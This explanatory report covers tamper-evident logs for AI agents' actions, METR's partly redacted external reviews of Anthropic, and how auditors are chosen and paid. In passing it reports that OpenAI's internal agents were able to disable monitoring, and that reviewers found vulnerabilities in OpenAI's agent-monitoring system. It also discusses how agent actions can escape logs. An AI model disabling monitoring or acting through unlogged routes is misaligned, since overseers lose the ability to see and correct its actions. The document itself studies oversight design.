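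Publishing hashes less often gives the shop more time to rewrite entries. With a daily hash, if an agent broke into another company at 9 a.m., its operator would have most of the day to alter the record. A custodian could receive each hash immediately and publish it later, which would prevent this without showing the public when each event happened.

### SCITT and the 2026 drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a general design for such a service. It is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, and was intended for records about products such as software. It works in four steps:

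1. A company signs a statement, which can contain a hash in place of the private material.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against its rules for admission.
3. The service adds the statement to a transparency log and returns a signed receipt.
4. Anyone who later receives the statement can check the receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log.

Two proposals from 2026 apply this design to agents. Birkholz and colleagues define a common format for the full record, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. A company could sign a record in this format and register it with a SCITT service. They warn that the messages and results may contain personal data, so the full records would need restricted access.

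*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes logging much less. The log would record when a platform creates an agent, suspends it, reinstates it, starts to retire it or revokes its identity, but not what the agent does in between. These entries could be public with little harm to customers. They would help someone check whether an agent was still authorised on the day it sent an email, but not what the email said.

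Hood argues that an agent cannot forge its own record under this system because the platform signs the entries. This helps if the agent has been compromised. But the platform also runs the log and is the only one allowed to submit entries, so a dishonest platform could leave out an embarrassing one. Outside witnesses could sign the log's state to show that everyone sees the same list, but Hood leaves their exact role to a later version.

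The draft also contains a circular dependency. A new agent's log entry has to include the agent's identifier, which is a hash of a document containing the log's receipt, and the receipt includes a hash of the entry. None of the three can be created first, so the design can't be built until this is corrected.

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards, and Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless replaced. Birkholz and colleagues' draft was due to expire on 29 August 2026 and Hood's on 27 November. Hood also overstates Article 12 of the AI Act by writing that it requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance". The article requires automatic recording and does not mention hashes or signatures.

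### Actions that never reach the log

A matching hash can't show that an entry was true when the shop published it. If the shop's software writes "approved by supervisor" whenever a timer runs out, the hash will still match even though the entry is false.

Birkholz and colleagues aim to ensure that a recording matches the actual conversation. A signature alone can't do that, so they would add evidence from the computer about how it made the recording. This could help show that nobody had replaced the recording program with one that falsifies recordings. But an agent might still act through a route that the program doesn't monitor.

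Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. With numbered entries, an auditor will notice that 317 is missing between 316 and 318, but not that an action never received a number. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how a company reports incidents could design an attack that stays out of the reports. OpenAI has already disclosed that agents working inside the company were able to disable monitoring.

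An auditor can find some omissions by comparing the log with a record someone else keeps. If the payment company has processed 212 refunds and the shop's log lists 209, three are missing. This comparison works for payments and emails, which always pass through another system. It works poorly for an agent that only reads files, because there may be no second record of what it read.

The newspapers' dispute with OpenAI involved similar difficulties, because OpenAI stored the conversations, drew the sample and replaced the ones it could not retrieve. If OpenAI had published a hash of each conversation when it stored it, the newspapers could have checked whether the ones they received were genuine and how many were missing, though they still could not have read any that OpenAI had deleted.

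### Who could refuse an unlogged action

Certificate logs are fairly complete because browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. An agent's actions have no single equivalent of the browser, but several organisations control something that agents need:

- Payment companies could refuse a transfer.
- Email providers could refuse to deliver a message.
- Cloud companies could refuse to start a program or change a database.
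- An employer could route all of its agents' tool calls through one gateway that the agents can't alter.

In the shop's case, the gateway would log the refund, obtain a receipt, and send the log entry, its salt and the receipt to the payment company. The company would pay only if the receipt was valid and the logged refund matched the one requested. It needs to know the customer and the amount anyway, so it would learn little new.

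Payment companies are probably the best placed to start, because they already reject suspicious transactions and lose money when fraud gets through. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has shoppers sign what they allow an agent to buy. The signed approval shows the agent had permission, and a receipt from a log could be attached to it. Hood's proposal would let a service check that an agent's identity is in a log. This is easier, but a registered agent could still take unlogged actions.

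If only one company required receipts, it would lose business to competitors that did not. No payment or cloud company has as much power over agents as Google had over certificate authorities. A law, or a rule agreed by the large card networks, could make all companies start requiring receipts at the same time. The checks would also have to be fast, since an agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a person takes to approve one. Operators of agent logs could save time as certificate log operators do, by promising to add an entry later.

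A gateway that refuses unlogged actions would not have stopped the hypothetical hospital supplier's agent from forwarding the patients' details. The agent sent them in an ordinary email, which the gateway would have logged correctly and the email provider would have delivered.

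## Outside reviewers who see unredacted company evidence

An AI company can let outside reviewers read its confidential records and publish their conclusions. The public then learns what the reviewers think but sees only part of the evidence. Unlike NASA, which mostly passes on what pilots tell it, these reviewers also judge whether the company has described its own risks correctly.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026. METR publicly disagreed with the company in its reports, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see.

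### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

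Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests:

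- Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed.

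Anthropic's safety policy sets an acceleration threshold of roughly double the normal pace. METR's estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, and its margin of error extends both above and below it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

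METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could speed up other developers. This is plausible for the estimates of progress in training methods, which might show a competitor how much it could gain by improving its own methods.

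The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a bigger loss to the public. METR found nothing obvious that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which may be its most worrying conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the redaction but would rather have the redacted report than none.

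METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that readers shouldn't have to. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Cotra lists three benefits of publishing as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists can tell a competent reviewer from one who is too friendly to the company. They can also join debates about safety standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from going faster. And developers can learn safety methods from each other, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. Cotra thinks METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard, and tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about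 as good as mine". The November report does not give readers enough evidence for that to be true.

Publishing what Anthropic removed would probably have helped other developers' safety work only a little, because most of it seems to concern how fast Anthropic's research was moving, not how to make models safe. It might also have helped competitors speed up.

Anthropic also controlled some of the questions METR could examine. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that the question is still open.

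### Two public disagreements

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, which METR criticised for its small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

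METR had to reach the same conclusion from other evidence, including its own tests of the model. After Anthropic planned corrections, METR published both its original review and an updated one. Readers can compare the two to see what the company changed under criticism.

The second disagreement depended on access to a confidential document. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

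METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Nobody could have noticed this omission without reading both versions.

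METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The review may have contributed, but Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might meet the threshold soon.

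METR has had less control over other publications. METR (2026) drafted its September summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

### What readers can still check

Anyone can collect the test scores of Anthropic's released models and calculate how fast they have improved. But Mowshowitz points out that these scores alone are compatible with steady progress, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models that METR knew about. If Anthropic later releases some of them, outsiders can test them and check whether their scores were accurate.

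METR also published the range from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers can see how much the result depends on its choices. They can't check the guess that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, or the forecasts.

Redaction has mattered less in other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report and assessed the redactions. Readers who can't see the hidden text can then at least learn whether an outside reviewer thought there was a good reason to hide it.

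Outside reviews can also leave repairs unchecked. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system. The reviewers would need to come back to check the fixes, which METR has not verified, according to Bot Mutiny.

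### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It can afford to refuse fees. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

But METR still needs companies to let it in, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. During the four-company trial, its need for good relations affected which redactions it contested and led it to leave out some claims. Reviewers can also have personal conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

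Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test, but its work arguably depends on Anthropic, since it can't do these reviews without the company's permission. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has more to lose commercially than METR does by upsetting the company.

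How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire pollution auditors. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

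A company that can choose its reviewer can keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of accepting a weak safety argument. If the company could try all five and publish only a favourable review, it would have an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Requiring the company to disclose every reviewer it hired, including those whose work it stopped, would make this harder.

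### Where the auditors' findings go

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by the end of the year.

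The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing the deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the next steps as control standards and board reviews in January. The deadlines don't appear to require auditors to publish their findings or send them to the government. The findings would most likely go to the company that hired the auditors, including its board.

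A private report can still be useful, because directors may learn something from it that managers had not told them. But the public would not learn whether the auditor disagreed with the company. The company could announce that it had met the deadline even if the auditor had condemned its safety measures.

California passed two laws on outside reviewers in 2026. The governor describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

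A 2025 draft of SB 813 had verification organisations send the attorney general and the Legislature a yearly report combining information about many models, while a draft of AB 1405 from the same year had auditors give their reports to the companies they audited. Legislators may have changed these provisions before the governor signed the bills.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who receives the findings |
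|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic; the public gets a redacted report |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company and its board |
| SB 813, 2025 draft | The developer, from approved organisations | The developer; state officials get combined information once a year |
| AB 1405, 2025 draft | The audited company | The audited company |

A register lets people check who auditors are and makes it easier to exclude dishonest ones, but it does not reveal what they found. If California adopts the governor's proposal for mandatory outside testing, legislators will also have to decide who can read the results.

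Showing the full METR report to officials who must keep it confidential would not speed up a competitor, so Anthropic's reason for its redactions does not justify withholding the report from a regulator. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but Anthropic writes those summaries itself. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the acceleration.

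Every additional reader also gives attackers another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

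### Weaknesses in encryption

The strongest case for sealing a finding comes from cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found with AI. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

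The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. But if a widely used method of encryption fails, it fails for everybody who uses it, and replacing it can take years. Attackers may also have stored encrypted messages to read later, and no repair can protect those. By contrast, publishing METR's evidence would mainly have helped Anthropic's competitors, though a faster race between them could also harm the public.

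Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a request from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that OpenAI and Anthropic stop cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasons that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Two competing companies both had weaknesses to report, which supports this. If a rival state is likely to find the same flaw soon, secrecy gives only a short delay, and people have to use that time to build and install something better, which requires researchers who understand the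 flaw.

Findings about encryption should go to people whose only job is to repair it, as well as to the NSA, with a date set for reconsidering whether to publish them. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays unrepaired. It once used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before warning the company. Somebody stole the NSA's method, and in 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

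### Answering a question without showing the data

Sometimes an outsider needs only the answer to a predefined question, such as whether any training run in a company's log used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Two techniques can provide that answer without revealing the log.

The first is a secure computing environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The company and the regulator agree on a program, and the company loads its encrypted log. The processor runs the program and releases only a "yes" or "no" and a signed statement identifying the program. The regulator has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such environments.

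The second technique is a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides both balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, so your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

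Similarly, a company could publish a salted hash of its log and later prove that every training run in it was below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such proofs are practical for comparing or adding up entries, but proving that a company carried out a large model's entire training as claimed would take far too much computing.

Both methods can still leak information if outsiders may ask as many questions as they like. Someone who repeatedly asks whether a total is above a certain figure can halve the range of possible answers with each question, so ten questions can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The company and the regulator therefore need to agree on the questions beforehand or limit their number.

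Neither technique can show that the log is complete and accurate. If a company leaves out its largest training run, the processor will correctly return "no" and the proof will be valid, because both cover only the data the company supplied. A regulator would have to look for the missing run elsewhere, for example by comparing the log with electricity use or the number of chips the company owns.

Work like METR's is also hard to reduce to a question fixed in advance. A program could have calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. But METR's criticism was that "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers the wrong impression, and someone had to read both versions of the report to see that.
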